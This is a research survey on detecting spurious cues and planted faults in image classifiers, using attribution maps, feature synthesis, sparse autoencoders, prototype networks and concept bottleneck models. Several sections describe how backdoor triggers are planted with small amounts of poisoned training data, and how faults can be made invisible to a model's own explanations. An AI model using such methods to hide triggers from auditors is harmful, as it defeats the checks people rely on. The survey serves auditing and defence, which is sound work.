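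A reply published the same year, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), argues that some explanations may reveal unsuspected cues after all, and proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on that task. Results also differ between tasks. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) reports a negative result for explanation maps for classifiers that detect AI-generated pictures, but several methods beat a random baseline on ordinary photographs of objects.

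### Searching many pictures at once

A person looking at maps one by one can easily miss a cue that matters in only a few pictures. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) examines SpRAy, a method that sorts the maps of many pictures into clusters. Pictures that the network labels for the same unusual reason tend to share a cluster. SpRAy can also use maps of deeper layers, which people can't read directly. This helps with cues that cover the same pixels, such as a colour cast and a background texture.

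Kang (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, used a method closer to Carter's, removing one patch of the picture at a time and recording the effect. On ImageNet, networks with the same design relied on spurious cues to very different degrees, depending on how they were trained. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) needs no person to inspect the results. It links the concepts inside a network and lists those that a label depends on but that rarely appear with it in unbiased pictures. Its examples include cues for "freight car" and "hummingbird".

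All of these methods need pictures that contain the cue. If a forklift in the corner changes every label to "freight car", but no available picture has a forklift there, researchers can't map the cue or remove it. A stop-sign classifier that misreads red shirts presents the same problem. Maps of a thousand real signs might give a useful hint by marking the red and the lettering, but someone would still have to think of testing the classifier on shirts.

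### The auditing game

Researchers can plant such hidden triggers in a network to test whether a tool finds them. The idea goes back at least to a game that Chris Olah's team played at OpenAI, which Evan Hubinger described in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019). One researcher secretly alters a network, for example so that it labels any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another has to identify the change using only tools that examine the network's insides, without looking at its errors. Olah hoped that people who could do this reliably would also find faults that nobody had planted.

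Casper, Li and colleagues, in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), turned the game into a benchmark. They planted 12 faults in ResNet50, an ImageNet classifier, by training it further on pictures that included a few with wrong labels. There were four faults of each kind:

| Kind of trigger | Example | How often the 4 triggers worked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patch pasted onto the picture | A smiley face changes any label to "bullfrog" | 92–98% |
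| Style applied to the whole picture | A jellybean texture changes "piggy bank" to "ruler" | 82–100% |
| Object naturally in the scene | A fork changes any label to "cicada" | 31–43% |

For each patch or style, the researchers altered and relabelled only one training picture in 3,000. The network's accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by 2.9 percentage points, and someone who checked only that accuracy would have had little reason to suspect sabotage.

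### Sixteen kinds of map against an edge detector

The researchers first tested attribution maps on pictures that already contained the trigger, an advantage the maps wouldn't have in practice. They used 16 methods to make maps of 100 pictures with pasted patches, and measured how well each map correlated with the patch's position. For comparison, they used an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without using the classifier.

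Only occlusion beat the edge detector consistently. Five other methods did somewhat better than the edge detector on average, and the remaining ten did not. Five of the six methods that alter the picture and observe the result beat it on average, compared with only one of the ten based on gradients.

The scoring may favour occlusion, whose blocky maps resemble a square patch. A map that marked only the smiley's eyes would score low even if the network relied only on the eyes. Even so, a tool that scores no better than a program with no access to the network is a poor guide to how the network classifies images. Casper and colleagues also warn that occlusion is known to perform poorly on very small or very large cues and on cues that work in combination.

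### Making the trigger from scratch

Image synthesis avoids the need for pictures that contain the trigger. It starts from a label and searches for an image that produces it. A typical version looks for a patch $\delta$ that works wherever it is pasted:

$$\delta^* = \arg\max_\delta \; \mathbb{E}_{x,r}\big[\log p_t(x \text{ with } \delta \text{ at position } r)\big] - \lambda R(\delta)$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability of the label being investigated, the average runs over many pictures $x$ and positions $r$, and $R$ penalises noisy patches. Without such a penalty, the search tends to return coloured static that affects the network but that people can't interpret.

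Casper and colleagues tested seven existing methods and two new ones. The most successful existing method adjusts the internal numbers of an image generator instead of the pixels, so its patches look more like real things. One of the new methods retrains the generator to produce a range of such patches. The other, SNAFUE, makes artificial patches, searches 265,457 real pictures for those with the most similar features, and keeps the ten that best fool the classifier. In separate tests on another classifier, SNAFUE found a fault nobody had planted, in which a picture of a cat pasted onto a photocopier can change the label to "printer".

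To find out whether the images help people, the researchers surveyed 1,000 participants in ten groups of 100. Each group saw the ten best images that one method had produced for each fault, and one group saw the images from all nine. People then chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would score 12.5%. These are the averages for each kind of fault:

| Images shown | Patches | Styles | Natural objects | All 12 |
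| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Images that most excite the label's output, best version | 62% | 6% | 45% | 37% |
| Patches optimised pixel by pixel | 48% | 18% | 25% | 30% |
| Patches from an adjusted generator | 51% | 12% | 80% | 47% |
| Patches from a retrained generator | 42% | 13% | 71% | 42% |
| SNAFUE | 29% | 10% | 77% | 39% |
| All nine methods together | 58% | 8% | 81% | 49% |

Averaged across all kinds of fault, people found the fault 49% of the time at best, but the rate varied widely by kind. With all the images, they named natural objects 81% of the time. These faults most resemble the everyday errors in this field, in which an ordinary object in view changes the label. For styles, people shown all the images did worse than guessing, so the images must have led them to wrong answers.

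It was also hard to predict which methods would work. Patches from the adjusted generator helped 98% of people identify the fork, but only 1% did so with patches from the retrained generator, a closely related method. An engineer who tried only one method and found no fault would therefore have had very little evidence that the classifier was sound.

The test was easier than real debugging. The methods were given the label to investigate, while an engineer might have 1,000 labels to check, and people picked from a list that included the right answer.

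### The 2024 competition

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes the two challenges in the competition that followed. The first was to beat 49% on the original 12 faults, and a team led by Jieun Yun set a new record with an improved version of the retrained generator. The second was to name, without the list, the triggers of four more faults in the same network, which the organisers had kept secret.

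| Label the trigger produces | Secret trigger | Correct guesses, out of 5 teams |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lawn mower | Spoon | 5 |
| Drum | Carrot | 3 |
| Coho salmon | Chair | 4 |
| Punching bag | Potted plant | 3 |

Yun's team and Angus Nicolson, who entered alone, named all four triggers. The two teams that missed the carrot guessed a barrel and a basket. These results are better evidence than the survey, because the entrants had no options to choose from.

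Nicolson's method, TextCAVs, tests for a trigger using a word, such as "carrot", and needs no pictures of it. It uses CLIP to turn the word into a list of numbers, then converts that list into a direction among the classifier's own features. It then calculates how much the logit for "drum" would rise if the features moved in that direction. To choose among thousands of words, Nicolson subtracted the same figure for an ImageNet classifier without the planted faults, which left the words that affected only the altered one.

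Yun's team also compared the altered network with a clean one. Both perfect scores therefore relied on a clean network, which an engineer with a naturally faulty classifier doesn't have. A second network trained on the same photographs would probably have picked up the same spurious cues, so the comparison wouldn't reveal them.

Casper and colleagues conclude that at least one method can now help people find every patch and natural-object fault in the benchmark. The style faults remain unsolved, perhaps because a texture spread over a whole picture is hard to display or describe.

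### Planted and natural faults

Planted faults are useful for testing because the right answer is known, but they are probably easier to find than natural ones. Training tends to link a planted trigger to its label unusually strongly, and the researchers chose triggers that anyone would recognise. A natural cue such as the sky along the top of a street photograph is weaker and harder to recognise, and would have been an unlikely choice for the list of eight options.

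Casper and colleagues point out that a network learns to link forks with cicadas in much the same way as any ImageNet classifier learns to link forks with food. The faults triggered by natural objects were the weakest of the three kinds, working less than half the time, yet people found them most easily, so the strength of the link can't be the only thing that makes a fault easy to find. A tool that fails on planted faults is unlikely to do well on similar faults that arise without planting, but success with forks and carrots is little evidence that a tool can find faults involving borders or blur.

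### Splitting features into parts

Most of the tools above work with pixels or whole labels, but a sparse autoencoder works on the features in between. A single number in a network's feature list often responds to several unrelated things, because the network has to record more patterns than it has numbers. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the list as a much longer one in which nearly every entry is zero for any given picture, in the hope that each entry will stand for one thing. Researchers call these entries features too, but this report uses the word "parts" to avoid confusion.

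Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, gives a simple version. The autoencoder turns a list $x$ of 768 numbers into a list $z$ of 8,192 parts, and then rebuilds the original from them:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{MSE}(\hat{x}, x) + \lambda\,\text{mean}(|z|)$$

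The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt list, and the second penalises active parts, so the autoencoder learns to use few of them. Unlike TCAV or a classifier built around named concepts, the autoencoder doesn't require anyone to name the concepts beforehand, but somebody has to work out afterwards what each part means, usually by looking at the pictures that activate it most.

Vision researchers adopted sparse autoencoders from work on language models. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) tested them on image encoders, models that combine images with text, and image generators, and reports that they were useful for all three.

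### Aircraft parts that didn't change the label

Sharma trained a classifier that recognised 70 families of aircraft with 92.2% accuracy. The classifier divides each picture into a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each with its own list of features. Sharma then used a sparse autoencoder to split the classifier's last features into parts. Many of these parts had a recognisable theme, such as landing gear, cockpits, passenger windows or the struts between a biplane's wings, but none responded only to its theme. For example, a part for the landing gear of a Boeing 737 also responded to engines.

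Sharma then chose eight parts and, for each, the 50 places in the test pictures that activated it most. One test blurred the picture around those places, and the other set the part to zero without changing the picture.

| Change | Average fall in the right label's logit | Label changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blur 3 by 3 cells around the active place | 4.50 | 22.0% |
| Blur 3 by 3 cells at random | 1.07 | 4.5% |
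| Set the part to zero everywhere | 0.10 | 0% |
| Set a random part to zero everywhere | 0.00 | 0% |

The parts were in regions that mattered, but removing a single part never changed the label. Sharma attributes this to the evidence being spread over many parts, so the others make up for the loss of one. Blurring nine cells also destroys much more than the landing gear, so the comparison exaggerates the difference. Sharma suggests removing several related parts together, which would be a better test. The repairs to CLIP for errors like the "iPod" apple worked by switching off several attention heads at once.

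The result means that a part of the classifier with a convincing name may not be the cause of an error. For example, if one part responded to red shirts, the classifier might still answer "stop sign" after that part was set to zero, because other parts that respond to red, lettering and chest-high objects would still contribute to that label.

### Working out what a part means

The names given to parts can be wrong. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) show in *From Activation to Intervention* that two parts can respond to almost the same places in the same pictures but represent different things, such as whether a pattern is present and how dense it is. To check what a part represents, the researchers turn it up or down and use a decoder to rebuild the picture from the altered features. If the spots on a bird become denser, the part probably represents density.

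They tested this by having GPT-5.6-Terra, an OpenAI model, predict which of two similar pictures would activate a part more. Random guessing would score 50%. The figures below are for parts from DINOv3, a general-purpose vision model.

| Evidence given about the part | North American birds | ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A written description | 62.8% | 74.1% |
| Pictures that activate it most | 66.3% | 74.7% |
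| The same, plus pictures that barely activate it | 73.0% | 76.9% |
| The same, plus the rebuilt pictures | 74.8% | 76.2% |

Rebuilt pictures helped a little with birds but not with ImageNet. Adding pictures in which the part being labeled was inactive helped more and takes almost no extra effort. Even with all the evidence, the model was wrong about a quarter of the time, so a written label for a part deserves some suspicion.

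### Chest drains and other shortcuts in X-rays

The most encouraging result comes from a test on chest X-rays in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, published in 2026 by Fel, Kowal and colleagues at the company Goodfire. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drain, which is clearly visible on an X-ray, so a classifier can learn to detect the drain instead of the collapsed lung.

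In the 1,152 training X-rays, every patient with a collapsed lung had a drain and no other patient did, so the classifier could use the drain alone to identify a collapsed lung. The researchers tested the classifier on four equal groups, one for each combination of lung (collapsed or not) and drain (present or not), and recorded its accuracy on the group where it did worst. It scored 33.3%, below the 50% expected from guessing. The same classifier trained on balanced data scored 56.0%.

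To find the shortcut automatically, they trained a sparse autoencoder with 12,288 features and kept the 120 that best separated the two kinds of patient. They then had Claude Opus 5.5 describe in words what each feature responded to and rate, from 0 to 10, how likely it was to be a spurious cue. Claude received no labels for drains. It gave 38 features a score of 8 or more, including ones for drains, the leads of heart monitors, text printed on the X-ray, and the black strip along the bottom border. Picture borders had also turned up in Carter's study five years earlier.

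The researchers then retrained the classifier with a penalty for relying on these cues. Several versions matched or exceeded the 56.0% from balanced data. The penalty acts on a group of related directions together, which addresses the problem in the aircraft study. Using eight directions worked better than using one.

The "automatic" system relied on the researchers' help to work out the directions. It used 600 further X-rays that they had balanced so that some sick patients had no drain and some healthy ones did. A hospital that didn't know about the shortcut would have had no reason to collect such a set. Chest drains are also a well-known shortcut in medical AI, and the language model's training data may have described them. Each test group had only 25 patients, so one more error lowers a group's accuracy by four percentage points.

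Still, the inspection didn't require anyone to name the cue in advance, the step at which most people in Adebayo's study failed. It worked because the X-rays contained drains for the parts to respond to. If none of the available pictures contained the cue, an engineer would still need image synthesis or a list of words to try.

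## Classifiers built from prototypes or named concepts

Researchers use sparse autoencoders, attribution maps and image synthesis to explain trained classifiers. Some researchers instead build classifiers that are interpretable by design, which compute each label from intermediate results that people can supposedly read. A prototype network compares parts of a picture with stored parts of training pictures. A concept bottleneck model first scores named concepts, such as "red", and computes the label only from those scores. In principle, an engineer could find the cause of an error by reading these intermediate results.

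### How a prototype network reaches a label

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced the best-known prototype network, ProtoPNet, and trained it to recognise 200 species of bird. It labels a picture in four steps:

1. An ordinary image network turns the picture into a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each with its own list of features.
2. The model compares every cell with every prototype. A prototype is a stored list of features from one patch of a training picture.
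3. For each prototype, the model keeps the score of the cell that matches it best.
4. It multiplies these scores by a weight for each label, adds up the results to get the logits, and applies the softmax.

The score for prototype $p_j$ is

$$s_j = \max_{z} \, \log\frac{\lVert z - p_j\rVert^2 + 1}{\lVert z - p_j\rVert^2 + \epsilon}$$

where $z$ runs over the 49 cells and $\epsilon$ is a small number that keeps the score finite when the match is perfect. In one example, a picture of a clay-coloured sparrow scored 3.954 against a prototype of that species' head and 1.447 against a Brewer's sparrow's head. If $\epsilon$ is negligible, the squared distances were about 0.02 and 0.31.

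Training needs only a species label for each picture, with no marking of parts such as heads or wings. Each species gets ten prototypes. Training pulls at least one patch of every picture towards a prototype of its own species and pushes the picture's patches away from the prototypes of other species. The researchers then replace each prototype with the nearest patch from a training picture of the same species, so that it can be shown as a photograph. Finally, they adjust the weights in the model's last step.

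For each prototype, the user sees a box around the matching part of the new picture, the training patch beside it, the similarity score and the weight. Chen and colleagues stress that the model uses these comparisons to choose the label, whereas an attribution map explains the choice afterwards. Their network was about as accurate as a similar one without prototypes.

A network like this might store patches of a stop sign's lettering, white border and corners. The print on Jason Carr's T-shirt would match all of them. The display would correctly show that the print looks like a stop sign, which explains the label but doesn't show that it is wrong. The display would be more useful for the plain red shirt. If one red patch supplied most of the score, an engineer could suspect that colour alone was enough to produce the label.

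### What a match means

A patch has a colour, a texture and a shape, and the display doesn't show which of them produced the match. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) addresses this by adding an explanation to each prototype. Ma, Zhao and colleagues display several training patches for each prototype in *This Looks Like Those* (2023). If the patches have only a shade of blue in common, the shade probably produced the match. Their method works with many existing prototype networks and leaves accuracy about the same.

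The box can also be misleading. Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025) explain in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* that the original display enlarges the 7 by 7 grid of scores to the size of the picture. This assumes that each cell describes only the part of the picture it covers, but a deep network mixes in information from a much wider area, so they trace the score back through the network to the pixels.

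Some prototypes show the background instead of the object. Chen and colleagues noticed this and tried to fix it by deleting those prototypes after training. But background prototypes can be useful to an engineer. If a stop-sign classifier had a prototype showing only sky, anyone browsing the prototypes could spot a shortcut that Carter's pixel-removal search would need a lot of computation to find.

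### How a concept bottleneck model reaches a label

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, divide the classifier into two parts:

$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$$

The network $g$ turns the picture $x$ into a score for each named concept, and $f$, which is usually much simpler, turns those scores into a label. Because $f$ receives nothing else, the label depends on the picture only through the concept scores.

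The design was tested on grading arthritis in knee X-rays using ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs, and on identifying 200 bird species using 112 attributes, such as wing colour. The method's main drawback is that people have to label the concepts as well as the answer in every training picture.

There are three ways to train the two parts. Independent training teaches $f$ from the true concepts. Sequential training teaches $g$ first and then teaches $f$ from the scores that $g$ produces. Joint training teaches both at once by minimising

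$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_Y + \lambda \sum_j \mathcal{L}_{C_j}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_Y$ measures errors in the label, $\mathcal{L}_{C_j}$ measures errors in concept $j$, and $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts matter.

| Model | Birds identified correctly | Typical error in arthritis grade |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 76.0% | 0.435 |
| Sequential | 75.7% | 0.418 |
| Joint | 80.1% | 0.418 |
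| Ordinary network | 82.5% | 0.441 |

The bottleneck did not reduce performance on X-rays, but it lowered accuracy on birds by between two and seven percentage points. The bird models got about 97% of the individual concepts right.

A user can also change a concept score and see what happens to the label. If the model mistook a flaw in the X-ray for a bone spur, a radiologist could set the bone spur score to zero, and $f$ would compute a new grade. When Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections, accuracy rose well above that of the ordinary network.

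### The T-shirt in a concept bottleneck

Suppose a concept bottleneck model has to decide whether an object is a stop sign. It has four concepts, each scored 1 if present and 0 if absent, and computes

$$z = 2\,(\text{red}) + 2\,(\text{octagon}) + 2\,(\text{STOP}) + 3\,(\text{post}) - 5, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The last two columns show what happens if an engineer raises the penalty from 5 to 7.

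| Object | Concepts detected | $z$ | Probability | $z$, penalty 7 | Probability, penalty 7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stop sign on a post | All four | 4 | 98% | 2 | 88% |
| Shirt printed with a stop sign | Red, octagon, STOP | 1 | 73% | −1 | 27% |
| Plain red shirt | Red | −3 | 5% | −5 | 1% |
| Road worker's stop paddle | Red, octagon, STOP | 1 | 73% | −1 | 27% |
| Stop sign on a billboard with posts | All four | 4 | 98% | 2 | 88% |

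The model mistook the printed shirt for a stop sign because three concepts added up to 6, enough to overcome the penalty of 5, even though it detected no post. The formula also predicts the result for a shirt reading "TPOS" without anyone having to print one. Red and an octagon alone give a score of −1, or a 27% probability of a stop sign.

Repairing the error is harder. With a penalty of 7, the model rejects the shirt, but it also rejects the road worker's paddle, which drivers must obey, and would reject the stop arm on a school bus. No choice of weights can separate the shirt from the paddle, because they have the same four concept values. The model accepts the billboard with or without the penalty, because the billboard has posts.

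The engineer could add a concept, "held in a hand", worth 3 points. With the penalty at 7, the paddle would get 88% and the shirt would stay at 27%. But the network $g$ would have to distinguish a paddle held in front of someone's chest from a print on their shirt, so most of the original problem would have to be solved in a part of the model that people can't interpret.

If the designers had not thought to include "post", the readout would be much less useful. With only red, octagon and STOP, and a penalty of 2, the road sign and the shirt would both get 4 points and 98%. The readout for the shirt would list three concepts, all of them present, and a sensible conclusion. An engineer would see nothing wrong with it, because the fault is a missing concept and the readout can list only concepts the model has.

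The example also assumes that $g$ detects each concept correctly. In photographs of real stop signs, the colour, the octagon, the word and the post nearly always occur together. A network trained on them could learn to output "post" whenever the word STOP appears. The shirt would then get 98%, and the readout would include a post that isn't in the image.

Koh and colleagues' bird data carry a similar risk, because every bird of a species was given the same attributes. A bird photographed from behind may be labelled "striped breast", which the network can learn to predict only by inferring the species from other cues. In *Attack logics, not outputs*, Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem with traffic signs by teaching the network shapes, colours and symbols from synthetic pictures, in which an octagon needn't have "STOP" written on it.

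### Users removing faulty prototypes

The best evidence that readable steps help people fix a classifier comes from Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*. Removing a prototype usually means retraining the network, which can take hours or days, and the network may relearn the same shortcut. Their method instead keeps the features and prototypes fixed and searches for other final weights $w$ that work nearly as well as the best ones, $w^*$. It approximates this set as

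$$\tfrac{1}{2}(w-w^*)^\top H\,(w-w^*) \;\leq\; \theta - \mathcal{L}(w^*)$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the training error, $\theta$ is the highest error allowed, and $H$ records how fast the error grows in each direction. To remove prototype $j$, the software looks for weights in this set with $w_j = 0$. If there are none, it tells the user that the prototype can't go without a loss of accuracy.

To test this with people, the researchers pasted coloured squares onto the training pictures of 100 bird species, using a different colour for each species, and left the pictures of another 100 species unchanged. The resulting network had 1,509 prototypes. The researchers judged 27 to be clearly faulty, because both the prototype and its closest matches showed only a square.

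The researchers asked people recruited online, without special training, to remove the prototypes that showed only a square. The 31 people whose work was accepted removed an average of 80.8 prototypes each, three times the number the researchers had counted as clearly faulty. Some of the extra ones probably showed a square and part of a bird. The whole task took about half an hour, including 2.1 minutes of computation. An earlier method took 94 minutes to compute the same removals. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by 0.5 percentage points, compared with 6.4 when the researchers simply set the unwanted weights to zero.

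These results are encouraging, but the researchers made the task easier by telling people what to look for, and a warning made a large difference in Adebayo's study of explanation tools. Even when told what to look for, many people did poorly. The researchers rejected 20 of the 51 submissions, either for finding two or fewer of the 27 prototypes or for removing more than two prototypes from pictures without squares. Only four people earned the bonus for finding every error within 30 minutes. When the researchers examined the network corrected by one person who had found all 27, they found seven more prototypes that were mostly square.

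Donnelly and colleagues also edited a skin-lesion classifier with 21 prototypes, ten of which missed the lesion or duplicated another prototype. They removed nine of these ten, and accuracy rose slightly, from 70.4% to 71.0%. The software warned them not to remove the tenth, and when they removed it anyway, accuracy fell to 57.9%.

They present this warning as an advantage because it prevents an unexpected loss, but it could also indicate a serious fault. If the tenth prototype matched a spurious cue, like the chest drains in the X-ray study, accuracy on pictures from the same collection would still depend on that prototype. Only testing on pictures from elsewhere could show whether the cue was spurious.

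### A concept model as an alarm

A concept model can also check another model's output. In *Interpretable Model-Agnostic Plausibility Verification for 2D Object Detectors*, Keser, Schwalbe and colleagues attached a small concept bottleneck model to the kind of object detector used in cars. Whenever the detector reports a person or a car, the system crops the image to the detected box and passes it to the concept model, which checks for five parts of a person, such as a head or a leg, and five parts of a car, such as a wheel or a door. If the two models' labels differ, the system raises an alarm, and an engineer can see which parts the concept model did or didn't find.

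The basic version's accuracy on people fell from 89% to 35% in artificial fog. The researchers therefore put a filter in front of the classifier that reduces the picture to edges and discards colour, which raised accuracy in fog to 85%.

They then tested how many hallucinated objects (boxes that overlapped no real object of the predicted kind) the alarm caught. Without further training, it caught 4% of hallucinated people and 12% of hallucinated cars. At best, about a quarter of its alarms about people and a third of its alarms about cars were correct. But the researchers inspected more than 50 of the missed cases and found that most were real objects that the dataset's labels had left out or marked badly, so the true catch rate may be higher.

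Further training on a second detector's mistakes raised the share of errors caught on this test, which also counted badly placed boxes as errors, from 1% to 95% for pedestrians and from 7% to 56% for cars. The share of wrong alarms also rose, to 28% and 19% respectively. It is unclear how readable the model's scores remained, because training it to separate good boxes from bad ones does not specifically encourage it to keep its "leg" score tied to legs.

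An alarm of this kind probably wouldn't go off for Carr's shirt, because the box would enclose only the print, which has the right outline and the right word. Even a "post" concept wouldn't help, because a real sign's post lies outside the box. Keser and colleagues suggest adding a small margin to each box for a different reason, but a larger margin would be needed to include the post.

### Birds recognised by car parts

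Prototype networks depend on the assumption that patches with similar features also look similar to people. Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues challenged this assumption in 2021 by showing that small deliberate changes to a picture, and even traces of image compression, could disrupt the matches. The following year, a large user study by Sunnie Kim and colleagues found that people shown an explanation tend to believe the label that comes with it, even when the label is wrong.

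Baniecki and Biecek (2025) tested the assumption in *Birds look like cars* by replacing the photographs. They took ProtoViT, a recent prototype network trained on 200 bird species. For each bird prototype, they searched a collection of car pictures for the part with the closest features. They then swapped in the car parts and trained the network a little longer.

| Size of network | Accuracy with bird parts | Accuracy with car parts |
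| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 million parameters | 84.5% | 77.8% |
| 12 million | 87.2% | 85.7% |
| 22 million | 86.1% | 83.6% |

The two larger networks were still correct about 85% of the time when their explanations consisted entirely of car parts. One explanation matched a small seabird's eye with a headlight, with a similarity score of 3.23 out of 4. Others matched blue feathers with blue paintwork.

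Part of the reason may be that a network with 2,000 prototypes doesn't need any one of them to be meaningful. A person can work out where a town is from its distances to enough landmarks, whatever the landmarks are. Similarly, 2,000 similarity scores may locate a bird in the network's feature space well enough for the final weights to identify it, even if each prototype is a door or a bumper.

The experiment shows that the photographs can change completely while the labels hardly change, so a person who checks that one bird's head matches another's learns little about what the network compared. The swap was deliberate and required full access to the model, and a network trained without such tampering shows patches from the right species. A user would notice a car bumper among the patches, but if the network matched two birds' heads only by colour, the user would still see a match between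 heads.

### Explanations that hide the cause

Baniecki and Biecek also planted faults in PIP-Net, a prototype network, so that a small patch in the corner of a picture would reverse the network's diagnosis. They used photographs of skin lesions and X-rays of bones. Normally the explanation would reveal such a fault by marking the patch. To prevent this, they added a training term that kept the features of a patched picture close to those of the original while the label changed.

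On skin lesions, the best version of this attack reversed 91% of diagnoses and lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by only 0.1 percentage points. In many examples, the explanation showed the same parts of the lesion as before and nothing in the corner. Another version, which could change the explanation, reversed up to 97% of diagnoses and sometimes produced convincing new evidence for the wrong diagnosis.

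Browsing all the prototypes doesn't expose the fault either, because the system illustrates them with ordinary pictures, none of which has the patch. Attribution maps also can't reveal a cue that appears in none of the available pictures. These attacks show that a network can use a cue that never appears in its explanations. But they need someone who can retrain the model, so they don't establish that accidental shortcuts are as well hidden.

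PIP-Net is supposed to decline to answer when a picture matches none of its prototypes. Baniecki and Biecek tested this by giving photographs of birds to their versions trained on skin lesions and bone X-rays. On average, these versions accepted about 65% of the birds as familiar, and they never declined to give a diagnosis. Baniecki and Biecek couldn't reproduce the better results that PIP-Net's original developers had reported.

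Concept bottleneck models have been recommended for uses where security matters, because people choose the concepts in advance and can check each one against the picture. The recommendation seems reasonable, but it comes with the caveat that nobody had yet tried to plant hidden faults in such models.

### Concept scores that carry hidden information

Concept bottleneck models have their own weakness, called leakage. A concept score is usually a number between 0 and 1, and its exact value can contain information unrelated to the concept.

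*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes a handwritten-digit model with concepts for only two of the digits. For any other digit, the correct answer for both concepts is "no", so correct answers can't distinguish a 7 from an 8. But the network might score "is a 3" at 0.01 for a 7 and 0.10 for an 8, because an 8 looks more like a 3. The second part of the model can learn to use that difference.

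The same thing could happen with the shirt. Suppose the designers left out "post", but the training pictures include some printed shirts. Joint training rewards the model for getting the label right by any means, so the "octagon" score might settle at 0.99 for signs on posts and 0.80 for prints on cloth. If the second part computes

$$z = 20\,(\text{octagon}) - 18$$

the sign gets 1.8 points, or 86%, and the shirt gets −2, or 12%. Both labels are right. The user sees "octagon: yes" both times, with no hint of why the labels differ. Worse, a user who notices the 0.80 and truthfully corrects it to 1 raises the shirt to 88%, so an accurate correction causes an error.

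*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) gives a formal definition. A concept leaks information about the label when

$$I(\hat{C}_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)$$

Here $C_i$ is the true concept, $\hat{C}_i$ is the model's score for it, $Y$ is the label, and $I$ is the mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A score can also leak information about other concepts. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) measures both kinds of leakage, averaging over concepts or pairs of concepts.

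*Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied these measurements to four designs, with one training run each. The original concept bottleneck scored 0.052 for leakage about the label, and two more elaborate designs scored 0.098 and 0.108. The fourth, ECBM, scored only 0.002 because it predicts the label from the picture and not from its concepts, which therefore don't have to carry extra information. A low leakage score therefore doesn't show that a model uses its concepts to predict the label.

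*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) proposes another test for leakage. It ranks the concepts by how strongly they are associated with the label, then trains a simple classifier on only the least relevant ones. If that classifier does better with the model's concept scores than with the true concepts, the scores must contain information beyond those concepts. The test can expose leakage even when the concept scores are accurate.

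A researcher can test whether a model uses its concepts by changing their values and checking how the label responds. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) tries both correct and wrong values. Labels should improve with correct values and get worse with wrong ones, but a model that bypasses its concepts will respond less to either. Accurate concept scores alone don't show whether the model uses those concepts. Dankworth and colleagues make a related point about classifiers that recognised signs from a coloured rectangle pasted onto each picture. Such a classifier can comply with a rule about red octagons simply because it never detects a red octagon.

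Using strict yes-or-no concepts removes most of the hidden information but can reduce accuracy. Koh and colleagues' jointly trained bird model was four percentage points more accurate than the one whose second part had learned only from true concepts, and leakage may account for some of that difference. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* warns that forcing a model to rely on its concepts alone can greatly reduce accuracy, most likely when the list of concepts is incomplete. An engineer diagnosing errors could use the drop as a sign that a concept such as "post" is missing.

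This is more pressing in newer models such as label-free concept models, which don't need concepts labelled by hand, usually because a vision-language model helps. According to *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), their concepts are never yes-or-no values, so a user correcting one has to choose a new activation level. The same paper cautions that if the second part of a model relies on leaked information, the concepts no longer mean what their names suggest, and correcting them may not have the intended effect.

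### People working with a concept model

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested whether the readout helps people in practice. In one study, 363 people judged whether emails were fraudulent. In the other, 342 people decided which of two sparrow species a photograph showed. Each person judged ten items, and the model was wrong about two of them.

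The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. The first had no help, and the second saw only the model's label. The third saw the label and which of six concepts the model had detected, such as "time pressure" in an email or "striped chest" on a bird. The fourth could switch the concepts on or off and see whether the label changed.

| Help given | Emails, all | Birds, all | Birds, when the model was right |
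| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 76% | 73% | 74% |
| Label only | 81% | 79% | 85% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% | 90% |
| Label and concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% | 89% |

Concepts added little to overall accuracy. In neither study was the difference between seeing the label alone and seeing the concepts too statistically significant.

The benefit on emails appeared when the model was wrong. In those cases, people who saw the model's concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the label. A readout is meant to help in such cases by giving people a reason to doubt the model's answer. But each person saw only two such emails, and the result was barely statistically significant ($p = 0.047$).

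The bird study didn't reproduce this result. When the model was wrong about a bird, the differences between the groups were too small to be reliable. People who could change the concepts were right on 60% of these pictures, or 65% excluding those who never changed a concept.

In both studies, people were more likely to change concepts that the model had got wrong than those it had got right. For birds, they changed 33% of the wrong concepts and 5% of the right ones. For emails, where the concepts are more a matter of opinion, they changed 22% and 9%. Changing concepts was associated with better answers for birds (88% against 79%) but not for emails (82% against 83%).

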